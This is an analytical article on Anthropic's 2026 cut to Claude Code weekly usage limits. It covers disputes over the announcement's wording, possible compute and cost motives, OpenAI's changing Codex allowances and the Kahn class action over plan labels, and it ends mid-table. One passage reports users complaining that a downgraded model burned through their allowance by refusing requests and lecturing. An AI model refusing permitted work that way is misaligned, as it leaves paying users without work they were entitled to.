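The AI Downside's *Claude Code's '25% Bigger' Weekly Limits Are a 17% Cut* (2026), an article on a blog that documents harms from AI, cites a report by the technology news site BleepingComputer that Anthropic deleted its first thread and posted a new one that stated the reduction. paddo rejected this account after finding both posts live with the same timestamp, and concluded that Anthropic had disclosed the cut from the start.

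The two accounts are compatible. paddo's check shows that Anthropic did not publish the surviving first post alone and add the second after complaints. But it is consistent with Anthropic deleting an earlier thread and reposting it with an extra sentence, since the deleted posts would no longer be on the account.

*Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026), an article on the Apple news site The Mac Observer, embedded the first post. X encodes the creation time of each post in its identification number, and this post was created at 16:47 UTC, or 9:47 a.m. in California. The article appeared 58 minutes after the post and already attributed the 17% figure to Anthropic. If the embedded post is the one that survives, Anthropic must have published any deleted thread before 16:47 UTC.

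These are the main accounts in order of publication:

| Account | Published | Source of the 17% figure | Deleted thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saini | August 29, 17:45 UTC | Anthropic | Not mentioned |
| Notebookcheck | August 29, updated August 30 | A reply in Anthropic's thread | Not mentioned |
| King of Computer Media | August 30 | A reply in Anthropic's thread | Not mentioned |
| The AI Downside | August 31 | Anthropic's reposted thread | Reported, citing BleepingComputer |
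| MindStudio | September 2 | Anthropic's reposted announcement | Reported without a source |
| paddo | September 4 | The second post in the thread | Rejected |

*Anthropic's "increase" feels like a downgrade with better PR* (claudenews, 2026), a comment dated August 29, mentioned "the deleted thread" and linked to BleepingComputer's article. The article therefore came out on the day of the announcement, when a reporter could have seen the first thread before it disappeared.

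The accounts that mention a deletion do not independently confirm it. Two cite BleepingComputer, and MindStudio cites no source and wrongly dates the announcement to August 30. The other early reports don't mention a deletion, but that is only weak evidence against one, because a thread that stayed up for only a few minutes would have been easy to miss.

Notebookcheck and King of Computer Media both describe users calculating the reduction themselves. This would fit equally well with an earlier thread having left out the figure or with those users having seen only the first post of the surviving thread.

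Anthropic probably did delete a thread, since BleepingComputer reported a specific event on the day it happened and nothing paddo found contradicts that report. The thread's contents are less certain. The AI Downside's account implies that it left out the 17% figure, but none of these accounts reproduces it. A screenshot or a link with an earlier ID number could settle whether the thread existed, and a screenshot could also show whether Anthropic disclosed the cut only on its second attempt.

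### Whether the wording misled

According to paddo, Hacker News commenters called the announcement "doublespeak" and "a straightforward lie". The accusation of lying does not hold for the surviving thread, because both percentages were correct. Le Monde Informatique also concluded that they were correct after the change took effect.

paddo and The AI Downside agree that a true statement can mislead if it leads people to expect something else. Both object that Anthropic led with the comparison that made the change look good. paddo is more forgiving, saying the cut "was not hidden", because the second post stated it plainly, but was "under-promoted".

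Some evidence suggests that the order of the posts mattered. Reece had trouble understanding the announcement, and enough raters found the Community Note helpful for X to publish it. Saini's headline mentioned only the 25% increase, although a subheading mentioned that current limits would drop. This evidence doesn't show how many subscribers misunderstood their new limit.

Anthropic's defenders point out that the company had always called the larger increase temporary. The help page supports them, since Anthropic called the increase a "limited-time promotion" there in July and still used the phrase in late August.

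This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic broke a promise to keep the limit at 150 units, but a weaker one to the complaint about wording, since a company can end an offer as its terms allow and still announce it unclearly.

On August 18, Anthropic said it hoped to make the 50% increase permanent. Eleven days later, it announced that it was "permanently raising" limits, but it was keeping only half of the increase. A subscriber who remembered the first message could more easily misread the second to mean that the full increase was now permanent.

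MindStudio goes further and says Anthropic expressed this hope at every extension. Vonk compared the August 18 message with the earlier extensions and found the hope expressed only in August. By Vonk's account, Anthropic had encouraged the expectation for less than two weeks, not all summer.

Another defense is that the permanent limit did go up. How much this means to subscribers depends partly on when they joined. Someone who subscribed in April had worked with 100 units and could see 125 as an improvement, but someone who subscribed in June had never had fewer than 150, so the advertised increase started from a level they had never used. The AI Downside similarly argues that people plan how much work to give Claude Code based on their current allowance, not on a limit from before the summer.

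The old standard still matters for judging the decision itself. Anthropic gave subscribers more than its published terms required, though the first post described the decision poorly.

Three of the critics (paddo, The AI Downside and MindStudio) suggested almost the same alternative announcement, which would have begun with the end of the temporary increase and then introduced the smaller permanent one. paddo's version would also have included the 17% figure and an example of a week's use on each plan.

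Anthropic had room to mention the reduction in the first post, which has about 200 characters, because X's basic limit is 280. Adding "That is 17% less than today" would have shown both comparisons to everyone who saw the post. The surviving thread as a whole disclosed the cut, but the first post on its own was misleading.

### What Anthropic gave as a reason

The August 29 posts do not explain why Anthropic lowered the limit or why it chose 125 units. Three news articles nonetheless attribute a reason to the company:

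- Saini wrote that Anthropic had chosen the limits after evaluating how much capacity it could "sustainably provide".
- Notebookcheck wrote that Anthropic had called the adjustment necessary for the platform's stability over time.
- King of Computer Media wrote that Anthropic had assessed the new level as sustainable.

None of the three quotes a statement or links to one. Their similar wording suggests a common source. Saini's article appeared so soon after the posts that any statement behind it must have reached the public or reporters within the hour. The source might have been a reply from an Anthropic employee or part of the deleted thread. The later articles may also have taken the explanation from earlier coverage.

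Even if Anthropic did use the word "sustainable", it would explain little. A company might find a limit unsustainable because it lacks the computers to serve everyone at busy times, or because subscriptions bring in too little money to pay for the work. New data centers could ease the shortage of computers, but the subscriptions could still lose money.

In its announcements, Anthropic came closest to giving a reason on August 18, when it warned about capacity over the following weeks. But the new limit has no end date. A short-term shortage could explain why Anthropic stopped offering 150 units in September, but not why it chose 125 as the permanent level instead of, say, 110 or 140.

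King of Computer Media, an outside observer, traced the episode to a period of poor quality in Claude Code that spring. By its account, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4, which made the output worse. A bug introduced on March 26 kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour, so the model seemed forgetful. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction meant to shorten answers, but it made the code worse.

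Anthropic acknowledged all three problems on April 23 and reset every subscriber's usage limits as compensation. King of Computer Media argues that the company then introduced the 50% increase to win back users who had left. If so, the August decision ended a marketing offer that had worked.

Winning back users may have been one motive, but the evidence is circumstantial. The increase began 20 days after the apology, but the article cites no statement from Anthropic that connects the two. It also wrongly says the offer was planned to last one month, not two. Anthropic had tied its other increases that May to new computing capacity.

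claudenews suspected that Anthropic was lowering expectations before a larger change to the way it counts usage, and took the phrase "visibility and control" as a hint of stricter metering. The comment itself allowed that this might be unfair. paddo treated the cut as a price change: because the monthly fee is public and hard to alter, a company with a flat subscription adjusts how much usage the fee buys. That describes the effect on a subscriber who uses the whole allowance, but Anthropic could have had that effect without aiming at it.

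### What followed the promised changes

Anthropic did not describe the "exciting changes" or say when they would arrive. Notebookcheck and King of Computer Media described them as new interface features, which is more specific than anything in the posts. paddo and The AI Downside both objected to the words "feel like", arguing that Anthropic was promising the impression of more usage rather than more usage itself. Anthropic gave no number or date, so nobody can say with confidence when it kept the promise.

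Some tools that fit the description were available within days. On September 2, MindStudio described a desktop app card that shows how close a user is to the limits, and a feature in both the terminal and the desktop app that automatically resumes a session once a limit resets.

The card gives users more visibility into their usage, though Claude Code already had the `/usage` command. The automatic restart gives them some control and can help them get more done. If an agent stops at 2 a.m. and the five-hour limit resets at 3, the work can continue while the programmer sleeps. But the weekly allowance stays the same, so the agent may use it up sooner. MindStudio does not connect either feature to Anthropic's promise, and both may have been in development or already released when Anthropic made it.

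A change to Claude Fable's weekly limit would have mattered more. King of Computer Media reported that Anthropic would remove this separate limit on September 14 and let subscribers divide their whole allowance among the models as they liked. For a Max subscriber who used only Claude Code, that could have doubled their Fable allowance from 62.5 units to 125.

Anthropic's later documentation contradicts this report. A help page covering the renamed Ultra plan and Fable 5.2, a newer version of the model, still lists a cap on Fable use of 50% of the weekly allowance. The cap applies to Max, Ultra and the premium seats on Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. Anthropic could have removed the cap in September and restored it later, but a mistake in the report is the simpler explanation.

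### The October 30 plan changes

Anthropic made its largest change to the individual plans on October 30, almost seven weeks after the cut. It renamed Max 5x to Max and Max 20x to Ultra, and removed the five-hour limit for Ultra subscribers with verified accounts. Weekly limits stayed the same.

Removing the five-hour limit let those subscribers use their weekly allowance faster. If a week's allowance on Max 20x covered about 4.2 full sessions, as estimated earlier, a subscriber had to start a fifth session to use it all, which took at least 20 hours because a new session could start only every five hours. A verified Ultra subscriber running many agents could now use a week's allowance in a single working day and then wait up to six days for the reset.

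This change helps people with deadlines, who no longer have to stop mid-afternoon. It can also make the plan feel larger without adding any weekly usage, which closely matches the wording of the August promise. That suggests a connection, but Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as competition or a wish to simplify the plan. The change didn't help Pro, Max or Team subscribers, who had received the same percentage cut in September.

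The new names dropped the "5x" and "20x" labels, which had referred to session allowances. Anthropic now described Max's weekly limit as five times Pro's and Ultra's as ten times Pro's. Pro, Max and Ultra cost $20, $100 and $200 a month, so all three provide the same weekly usage per dollar. The old labels had made the $200 plan look like twice the value of the others.

The weekly limits did not change on October 30, so the multiples presumably described limits already in force in September. This supports the higher of the two earlier estimates, that a Max 20x subscriber lost ten times as much as a Pro subscriber rather than six times as much.

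The multiples gave subscribers some visibility by making plans easier to compare. Subscribers still could not tell how much work a plan included, because Anthropic did not publish Pro's weekly limit in tokens. October's new API credits provided extra usage, but only for work that runs through an API key.

Anthropic does not appear to have announced another change to the standard weekly limits by early December 2026. Nearly twelve weeks after the cut, a subscriber who used only Claude Code still had 125 units a week.

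## Computing capacity and the cost of flat-price subscriptions

Anthropic gave no reason for the cut. It may have had too few chips to serve everyone at the summer limit, or heavy subscribers may have cost more to serve than they paid. The company's warnings and contracts suggest that computing capacity was short in 2026. The evidence on cost is weaker. The heaviest users probably did cost more than their fees, but the financial figures Anthropic released in October do not show whether subscriptions as a whole lose money.

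### What a weekly limit can save

A data center can process only so many tokens per second, so Anthropic needs enough chips for its busiest hour. If demand exceeds capacity, Anthropic has to slow the service, turn some users away or limit how much each person can use.

The weekly limit applies regardless of the hour. A programmer who reaches it on Friday afternoon frees chips then, but not on Tuesday morning, when more people may be working.

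The weekly limit is therefore an imprecise way to relieve a shortage at peak hours. Anthropic had a more precise one, a rule that counted peak-hour work more heavily, but ended it for Claude Code in May. If peak hours had been the only problem in September, bringing back that rule would have been the obvious remedy. A cut in the weekly limit makes more sense if chips were short around the clock, which is possible because chips that subscribers leave free at night can train new models or serve other customers.

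The cut also saved much less than 17% of the computing that subscribers used, because it affected only people near the limit. If 90 of 100 subscribers use 40 units a week and the other ten use the limit of 150, they use 5,100 units in total. Lowering the limit to 125 reduces that total by 4.9%, to 4,850.

### The SpaceX agreement

Anthropic attributed its May 6 increase in the five-hour limits to new capacity, including the SpaceX deal. That deal gave Anthropic the use of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Because Colossus 1 was already running, the higher limits could start on the day of the announcement.

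According to youraireference.pages.dev (2026), which cites CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. That comes to about $45 billion over three years. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic might have kept the weekly increase temporary partly because the supplier can withdraw the capacity in 90 days. But Anthropic set no end date for the doubled five-hour limits, which relied on the same deal. Those limits were easier to sustain because they let subscribers work faster without raising the weekly total.

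Anthropic continued to buy capacity from SpaceX. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a series of deals between May and October worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. It is unclear how much of this capacity was available by September 14.

### The Lambda and Nscale agreements

On August 31, two days after Anthropic announced the cut, news broke that it had signed a $35 billion agreement with Lambda, a cloud provider backed by the chipmaker Nvidia. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) attributes the news to a person familiar with the deal.

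The agreement runs for six years and covers about 350 megawatts of capacity with Nvidia chips. The industry measures data centers by electrical power, which limits how many chips they can run. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that also builds data centers, is developing the site in Nueces County, Texas.

The order of the announcements does not show which decision came first. A contract of this size takes time to negotiate, so the people who chose the new limit may have known about the deal. But it could not have supported a higher limit in September, because the data center was still under construction. eNCA's *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026), an AFP news agency article, gives no opening date for the center.

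Hut 8 has to finish the building and supply it with power before Claude can run there. Nvidia will lease the data center from Hut 8, and Lambda will pay Nvidia for access, according to a Wall Street Journal report that AFP cites. The chips also have to be installed and working before Lambda can provide any computing. Until then, Anthropic has a right to future capacity but can't use it to give subscribers more tokens.

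AFP also confirmed a recent agreement with Nscale, a London cloud provider, for capacity in West Virginia. It is larger than the Lambda deal, but the annual cost of both together is less than that of the original SpaceX deal:

| Supplier | Location | Approximate value | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, original deal | Memphis, Tennessee | $45 billion | 3 years | $15 billion |
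| Lambda | Nueces County, Texas | $35 billion | 6 years | $5.8 billion |
| Nscale | West Virginia | $45 billion | 6 years | $7.5 billion |

These are prices rather than amounts of computing, and the contracts may cover different chips and services.

### How strong the evidence of a shortage is

Anthropic described its need for computing capacity in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 before selling shares to the public. In passages that Forlini quotes, the company called the market for computing "intensely competitive" and warned that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing to Anthropic while developing their own AI products.

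Companies use this part of a filing to list anything that might go wrong, so the warnings do not show that Anthropic was short of chips in September. Anthropic's August 18 message is better evidence of a shortage, because in it the company warned of tight capacity over the following weeks.

The contracts show how much computing Anthropic expects to need. Estimates of the total commitments in its S-1 range from $542 billion (Forlini) to roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), partly because some include leases of chips and equipment. Forlini reports that between $125 billion and $150 billion of the commitments is for capacity that won't start until 2028 to 2031.

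Anthropic is also starting to equip its own data centers, with partners providing the buildings and power. It began signing leases and purchase agreements for them around September 30, too late to affect the September limit.

Williams (2026), who read the whole filing, reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic's sales were $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Press reports put third-quarter sales at $16.8 billion, which means quarterly growth slowed from about 147% to 45%. Williams raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, blames some of the slowdown on weaker models and stronger competition.

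Slower growth would have eased the pressure on capacity but not removed it. Anthropic still sold $5.2 billion more in the third quarter than in the second, and most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. Unless prices rose sharply, the company had to process far more tokens in the summer than in the spring.

### The weekly limit as a price

On a flat subscription, the usage limit determines the most work a subscriber can get for the monthly fee. Anthropic kept the fee the same but changed the limit twice, which changed the effective price of usage. The $200 plan costs about $46 a week, so a subscriber who used the full limit paid 46 cents per unit before May 13, 31 cents in the summer and 37 cents from September 14.

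paddo counts five such decisions in 2026, including the one on Fable 5, and calls the limit the only price lever on a flat plan. This is too strong, because the Fable 5 decision changed which models a plan included, and Anthropic can also raise the fee.

Lowering the limit has advantages over raising the fee. In the example of 100 subscribers, the cut raises revenue per unit by 5.2% and affects only ten people. To get the same increase by raising the fee, Anthropic would have to charge all 100 about $210 instead of $200, including the 90 who use little and might cancel. Customers billed annually would also normally not pay the higher fee until they renewed.

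Flat pricing depends on those light users. Among business customers on metered contracts, people who use Claude for non-coding work spend less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). If some subscribers use that little, their fees can help cover the cost of serving programmers who run agents all day.

The amount of work a subscription covers also depends on the model. Anthropic stated in its S-1 that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If the weekly limit counts usage in proportion to API prices, the same task would count for about 40% less on Opus 5.5. A subscriber who switched from Opus 5 could then do more work than in the summer, despite the 17% cut. Anthropic has not published how it calculates usage, so the actual gain could be smaller.

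### What the S-1 shows about costs

Most of the loss reported in Anthropic's S-1 is unrelated to subscriptions. The company had revenue of $16.286 billion and a net loss of $80.748 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Claude官宣取消5小时限额* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. About $72.4 billion of the loss came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became worth more, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash.

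The operating result is more informative because it leaves out these revaluations. Parekh reports an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year and an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter, which implies a first-quarter loss of about $1.67 billion. The second quarter was the first profitable one of the six that the filing covers.

Anthropic still made that profit in a quarter when it raised Claude Code's limits, though the higher limits may have reduced it. Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on May 6, and the 50% increase in weekly limits was in effect for 49 of the quarter's 91 days.

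Anthropic also did not have to cut subscribers' usage to pay its bills that autumn. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, and Parekh gives $131.7 billion for the end of June.

Anthropic's spending on computing has fallen relative to its revenue. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue, according to Parekh. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents per dollar, or $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion.

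This average can hide large differences between customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Sebastian Herrera and Jeremy Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of first-half revenue, or 80%, came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. Individual subscriptions are part of the remaining $3.2 billion.

Anthropic's company-wide results could be healthy even if flat-price subscriptions only covered their computing costs. Suppose these subscriptions brought in 20% of second-quarter revenue, about $2.3 billion, and cost the same amount in computing. All other customers would then have brought in $9.3 billion and used $3.3 billion of computing, or $2.83 of revenue for each dollar of computing. The company's overall ratio of revenue to computing costs would still be 2.08, the figure Tully reports.

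Rijo lists changing usage limits among the risks that Anthropic described to investors in its S-1, along with false answers and the retirement of older models. Anthropic therefore knew that changing the limits could affect its business, but the disclosure does not explain the September decision.

### $12,000 of tokens for $800

paddo cites a Hacker News commenter who pays $800 a month for a set of Max 20x accounts, enough for four at the standard price. The commenter estimated that the same tokens would cost about $12,000 at API rates, which is 15 times the fees. This is an anecdote about one unusually heavy user, and paddo allows that the true multiple could be closer to eight. The extreme $200 subscriber whom Anthropic described in 2025 was a similar case.

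The $12,000 is what Anthropic would charge, not what it spends, because API prices also have to cover research, salaries and profit. The cost of additional work also depends on when it runs. Anthropic has to pay for much of its capacity whether or not it uses it. Tully reports that 70% of $630 billion in infrastructure contracts is non-cancellable. A task that runs on an otherwise idle chip at night adds little to that bill, but at a busy hour it can displace another customer's work.

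The commenter's accounts break even if Anthropic spends 6.7 cents on computing for every dollar of API price, since $800 is 6.7% of $12,000. The table shows the result at other costs:

| Computing cost per dollar of API price | Cost of the commenter's usage | Left from $800 in fees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $600 | $200 |
| 6.7 cents | $800 | $0 |
| 15 cents | $1,800 | −$1,000 |
| 48 cents | $5,760 | −$4,960 |

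The 48 cents is the company-wide figure for the second quarter. It is probably too high for this purpose because it includes the computing Anthropic used to develop new models.

The 15 cents comes from Herrera and Kahn, who put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the half-year and research computing at another $9.7 billion. At least one of these figures must be wrong or include other expenses, because they add up to $12.1 billion, and Anthropic's total spending should be below $10.3 billion. It spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter and, by Tully's account, less than its revenue of $4.7 billion in the first.

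If serving costs were anywhere near 15 cents, Anthropic lost money on these accounts. With a multiple of eight instead of 15, the break-even cost would be 12.5 cents, and the accounts would come much closer to covering their costs. Neither case is much of a guide to a typical subscriber, who may use only a small part of the allowance.

The cut would have reduced the loss but not ended it. If the commenter had used the full summer limit, the cut would have lowered their usage from $12,000 of tokens to $10,000. Replacing the missing $2,000 with usage credits would cost $1,400 even at Anthropic's largest listed discount. A fifth account would cost only $200 and bring the total to 625 units (five accounts at 125 each), slightly more than the previous 600 (four at 150). The effective price increase for this user was therefore at most 25%, and the subscription remained far cheaper than the API.

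### Why scarcity and cost are hard to separate

A chip shortage raises the cost of serving subscribers who pay little for their usage. Suppose Anthropic can use an hour on a group of chips either to sell $15 of output through the API or to serve a heavy subscriber who pays the equivalent of $1. With enough chips, it can do both, but in a shortage, serving the subscriber costs it the $15 sale, even if running the chips for that hour costs only $2.

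The design of the cut fits this reasoning. Anthropic restricted only flat-price subscribers, whose extra usage brought in no extra revenue, and not customers who paid for the amount they used. During a shortage, it would have had a reason to do this even if subscriptions were profitable on average.

Investor pressure is another possible motive. In *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester described AI use as "partially subsidized" and predicted that this would not last once Anthropic had to show predictable profits. The September cut matches the prediction, but the earlier timing does not fit it well, because Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 by early June and was still extending the 50% increase in late August.

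The changes since September make it less likely that a temporary shortage fully explains the cut. On October 30, Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified Ultra subscribers, which allowed more intense use at busy hours. A company desperately short of capacity at peak times would have had good reason to keep that limit. The unchanged weekly limit still caps how much computing each subscriber can use for $200.

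## How developers, businesses and competitors responded

Some developers were already leaving Claude Code for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, before Anthropic announced the cut, and no one has published a count of how many more left because of it. No company appears to have said publicly that it changed its budget or supplier in response. OpenAI raised some Codex allowances in October, then corrected its metering in November, which made subscribers reach their limits sooner. That month, a judge allowed part of the Kahn lawsuit over Anthropic's plan labels to go ahead.

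### Developers who left before the cut

In the week ending August 22, Claude Code subscribers still had the full summer limit of 150 units, but several Hacker News users described canceling Claude or Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and moving to Codex or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collected their comments. The users complained about prices, unreliable desktop apps and companies that swapped models without telling anyone. One said that a downgraded model had used up the allowance by refusing requests and lecturing.

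These comments make it harder to blame the September cut for later departures. A developer who canceled in late September may have decided to leave in August, for reasons unrelated to the weekly limit. The complaint in the article's title is probably about the five-hour limit, which the cut didn't change, since a Pro allowance that runs out within an hour sounds like the allowance for a single session.

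Developers had also threatened to leave in May. Axios reported that Noah Zweben, a product manager for Claude Code, drew many critical replies on X when he explained new rules for using outside agent tools with a Claude subscription. Some people replied that they were switching to Codex. It is unknown whether they did, and people can easily post such a threat without acting on it.

### Several subscriptions at once

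Developers can also move work to a competitor without canceling anything. The blogger paddo argues that July's dispute over Fable 5 mostly led professional programmers to add subscriptions rather than drop them, so that many now carry three or four AI plans. If so, the 17% cut would nudge them to make more use of a Codex plan they already paid for. This is paddo's impression and isn't backed by survey data, but it fits developers' incentives.

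Suppose a developer wants 150 units of work a week and pays for both Claude's $100 plan and Codex. Claude covers 125 units, and Codex can cover the other 25 at no extra cost if its allowance has room. A developer without a Codex plan could add a separate Pro account for $20 a month. In Anthropic's October plan table, the $100 plan's weekly limit is five times Pro's, so the Pro account would supply exactly the missing 25 units. On the $200 plan, making up the equivalent shortfall takes two Pro accounts and costs $40. With either plan, the extra accounts raise the developer's Claude bill by 20%, and Anthropic keeps the customer and gains revenue.

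The Hacker News commenter who paid $800 a month for a set of Max 20x accounts was already doing this on a larger scale.

### Rationing the week

The best-documented accounts of rationing also predate the cut. Solomon Smith, who later joined Kahn's lawsuit, alleges that after upgrading to Max 5x he had to "ration or postpone usage" and change how he worked. Kahn's complaint also quotes other subscribers. One reported using half of the weekly Max 20x allowance by the third day while running a single copy of Claude Code. Another calculated from the records of ccusage, a usage tracker, that moving from Max 5x to Max 20x had increased the weekly allowance by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.5.

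The blogger Vonk had adopted a milder form of the same habit during the summer, scheduling heavy jobs for the morning after his weekly reset. The cut gave more people a reason to do the same.

Anyone who had used less than 83.3% of the summer limit had no reason to change anything. People who carry on as before seldom post about it, so collections of forum complaints tend to leave them out. The AI Downside criticizes the announcement but acknowledges that some users defended Anthropic, arguing that the end of a promotion is different from a downgrade.

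### Businesses

Most coverage of businesses has been advice to them. Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's "25% increase" to Claude Code limits is really a 17% cut* advises companies to recalculate their capacity and costs before committing to workflows that rely heavily on agents, and to track which teams depend on each tool and how often they reach a limit. Enterprise DNA sells AI agents and apps to businesses. Its article names no company that had followed the advice or lost work because of the cut.

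There is firmer evidence that businesses were struggling with the cost of AI agents in general. Axios, citing The Information, reports that ServiceNow and Uber had spent their full-year AI token budgets by May. But companies that exhaust a token budget are usually paying per token, and Anthropic's weekly limits do not apply to consumption-based contracts, so the September 14 cut would not have affected them.

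This may explain some of the silence. Small teams, which the cut did affect, rarely publish their software budgets. For a company on a seat-based Enterprise contract, the coming move to metered billing could matter far more than losing 25 units a week.

In May, before Anthropic cut the limits, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two free months of Codex. A team could use the offer to try Codex alongside Claude Code before deciding whether to switch. The number of teams that accepted is unknown.

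### OpenAI's changing allowances

On August 31, two days after Anthropic announced the cut, OpenAI said its 20x plan gave subscribers 20 times the weekly use of its cheaper Plus plan, with no five-hour limit. The statement addressed two common complaints about Claude, its session-based plan labels and its five-hour limit. It did not show that OpenAI's plan allowed more work, because OpenAI's multiple is based on Plus and Anthropic's on Claude Pro. Those two plans have different allowances, and neither company publishes them in tokens.

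OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, around the time of the cut, so developers who moved to Codex in September may have done so more for the new model than for the usage allowance.

The larger offer came on October 29, 45 days after the cut took effect. Thibault Sottiaux, the OpenAI executive in charge of Codex and ChatGPT, announced that OpenAI was doubling all usage limits on its $100, $200 and $500 Pro plans and on Business Premium, effective that day. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reproduces the announcement. The limits mainly govern Codex and ChatGPT Work, a tool for jobs such as building presentations.

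The $200 plan may not have gained anything. OpenAI had intended to reduce the plan's limits from October 29 without lowering the price, and the same post told those subscribers that their Work and Codex usage "will stay the same", which is hard to reconcile with a doubling. Perhaps the plan already had a temporary bonus, and doubling the standard limit offset its loss. If so, OpenAI kept usage at its existing level and called that an increase, although its subscribers, unlike Anthropic's, lost nothing. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI did not publish the allowances.

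The announcement is weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. Sottiaux attributed the decision on the $200 plan to feedback from OpenAI's customers, who had objected to a cut OpenAI had planned.

Anthropic announced its own plan changes the next day but did not match the doubling. Sottiaux replied under Anthropic's post that the company had better announce a 28-day reset period, according to 凤凰网, which described Anthropic's changes as an attempt to win and keep users.

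Some of OpenAI's changes in November reduced how much subscribers could use Codex. The company emailed Codex users that it had been undercounting some requests to its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026) reports that subscribers now reach their limits sooner at the same price, and that the email gave no figures. If the affected requests had counted for five-sixths of the proper amount, the correction would have reduced the work in an allowance by 16.7%, the same as Anthropic's cut. The actual reduction could be larger or smaller.

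OpenAI then announced that from December, ChatGPT, Work and Codex would share one usage allowance on its Plus, Pro and Business plans. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, reports that OpenAI will measure use in tokens instead of messages, so advanced models and complex tasks will consume more of the allowance. Quick replies from the Instant chat mode are exempt. Claude subscribers already had a shared allowance for chat and code, so the change removes one advantage OpenAI's paid plans had over Claude's.

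| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's change or statement | Likely effect for Codex users |
|---|---|---|
| May | Two free months for new business customers | Cheaper to try |
| August 31 | 20x plan gives 20 times Plus's weekly use, with no five-hour limit | Clearer comparison between OpenAI's own plans |
| October 29 | Doubled limits on Pro and Business Premium | More use, except perhaps on the $200 plan |
| November | Corrected undercounting of some requests | Less work per allowance |
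| December | One token-based allowance for chat, Work and Codex | Less left for coding after heavy use of chat |

A developer who left Claude in September for a more generous allowance saw that allowance change at least twice by the end of November. Developers could compare the two products reliably only by running the same work on both and watching how quickly each allowance ran down.

### The Kahn lawsuit

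Karl Kahn filed a proposed class action against Anthropic on June 14, 2026, eleven weeks before the company announced the cut. The case, number 3:26-cv-05763 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, concerns what Anthropic promised when it sold the Max plans, not the September cut.

Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that Anthropic's sign-up pages led customers to expect five times Pro's monthly usage from Max 5x and 20 times from Max 20x. It says Max 5x gave 3.5 times Pro's usage and Max 20x six to eight times. Kahn subscribed to Pro in June 2025, then moved to Max 5x in January 2026 and to Max 20x on April 21.

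These multiples come from the July 2025 emails that introduced weekly limits. Each subscriber received only the email for their own plan, so comparing the plans required all three emails. For Sonnet 4, the range of weekly hours on Max 20x was six times Pro's at both the low and high ends.

The "eight" comes from a weaker calculation for Opus 4. Anthropic gave Pro subscribers no estimate of Opus hours, so Kahn assumed that Pro had one-fifth of Max 5x's 15 to 35 hours, or three to seven. Max 20x's 24 to 40 hours would then be eight times Pro's at the low end and about 5.7 times at the high end. Kahn thus relied on the 5x label for Opus, although the complaint calls it false for Sonnet. If Max 5x had also given only 3.5 times Pro's Opus hours, Max 20x would have given four to 5.6 times Pro's.

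The complaint also disputes the 50% saving that Anthropic advertised on Max 20x. According to figures in the emails, a Max 20x subscriber who used the full weekly limit paid about 17% more per hour of Sonnet than on Max 5x, and 25% to 75% more per hour of Opus.

In October, Anthropic published its own weekly multiple for the Max 20x plan, which was ten. That is well above Kahn's estimate but half of what the plan's name appeared to promise. When the company renamed the plans, Mike Overell, who is responsible for Claude subscriptions, acknowledged that the Max 20x name was easy to misunderstand and apologized for the earlier communication, according to 梦瑶 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's article *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！*.

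### Anthropic's defense and the November ruling

Anthropic declined to comment when The Next Web reported on the lawsuit in June. Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* described a September 8 filing as a new class action. The filing was probably the consolidated complaint that added Smith as a plaintiff in the existing case.

On September 22, eight days after the cut took effect, Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the plaintiffs were ignoring the wording of its promises, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. Anthropic contended that customers should have understood the multiples to apply to each session, as one of its help pages explained.

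Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ruled on November 6 that the advertising was "plausibly misleading" (*Order on Motion to Dismiss*, Justia). He found that customers could reasonably expect five or 20 times more usage per month because they pay by the month. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026), citing Courthouse News, reports that the sales page had an asterisk after "more usage", but the explanation about sessions was two links away from the main sales pages.

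| Claim | Result on November 6 |
|---|---|
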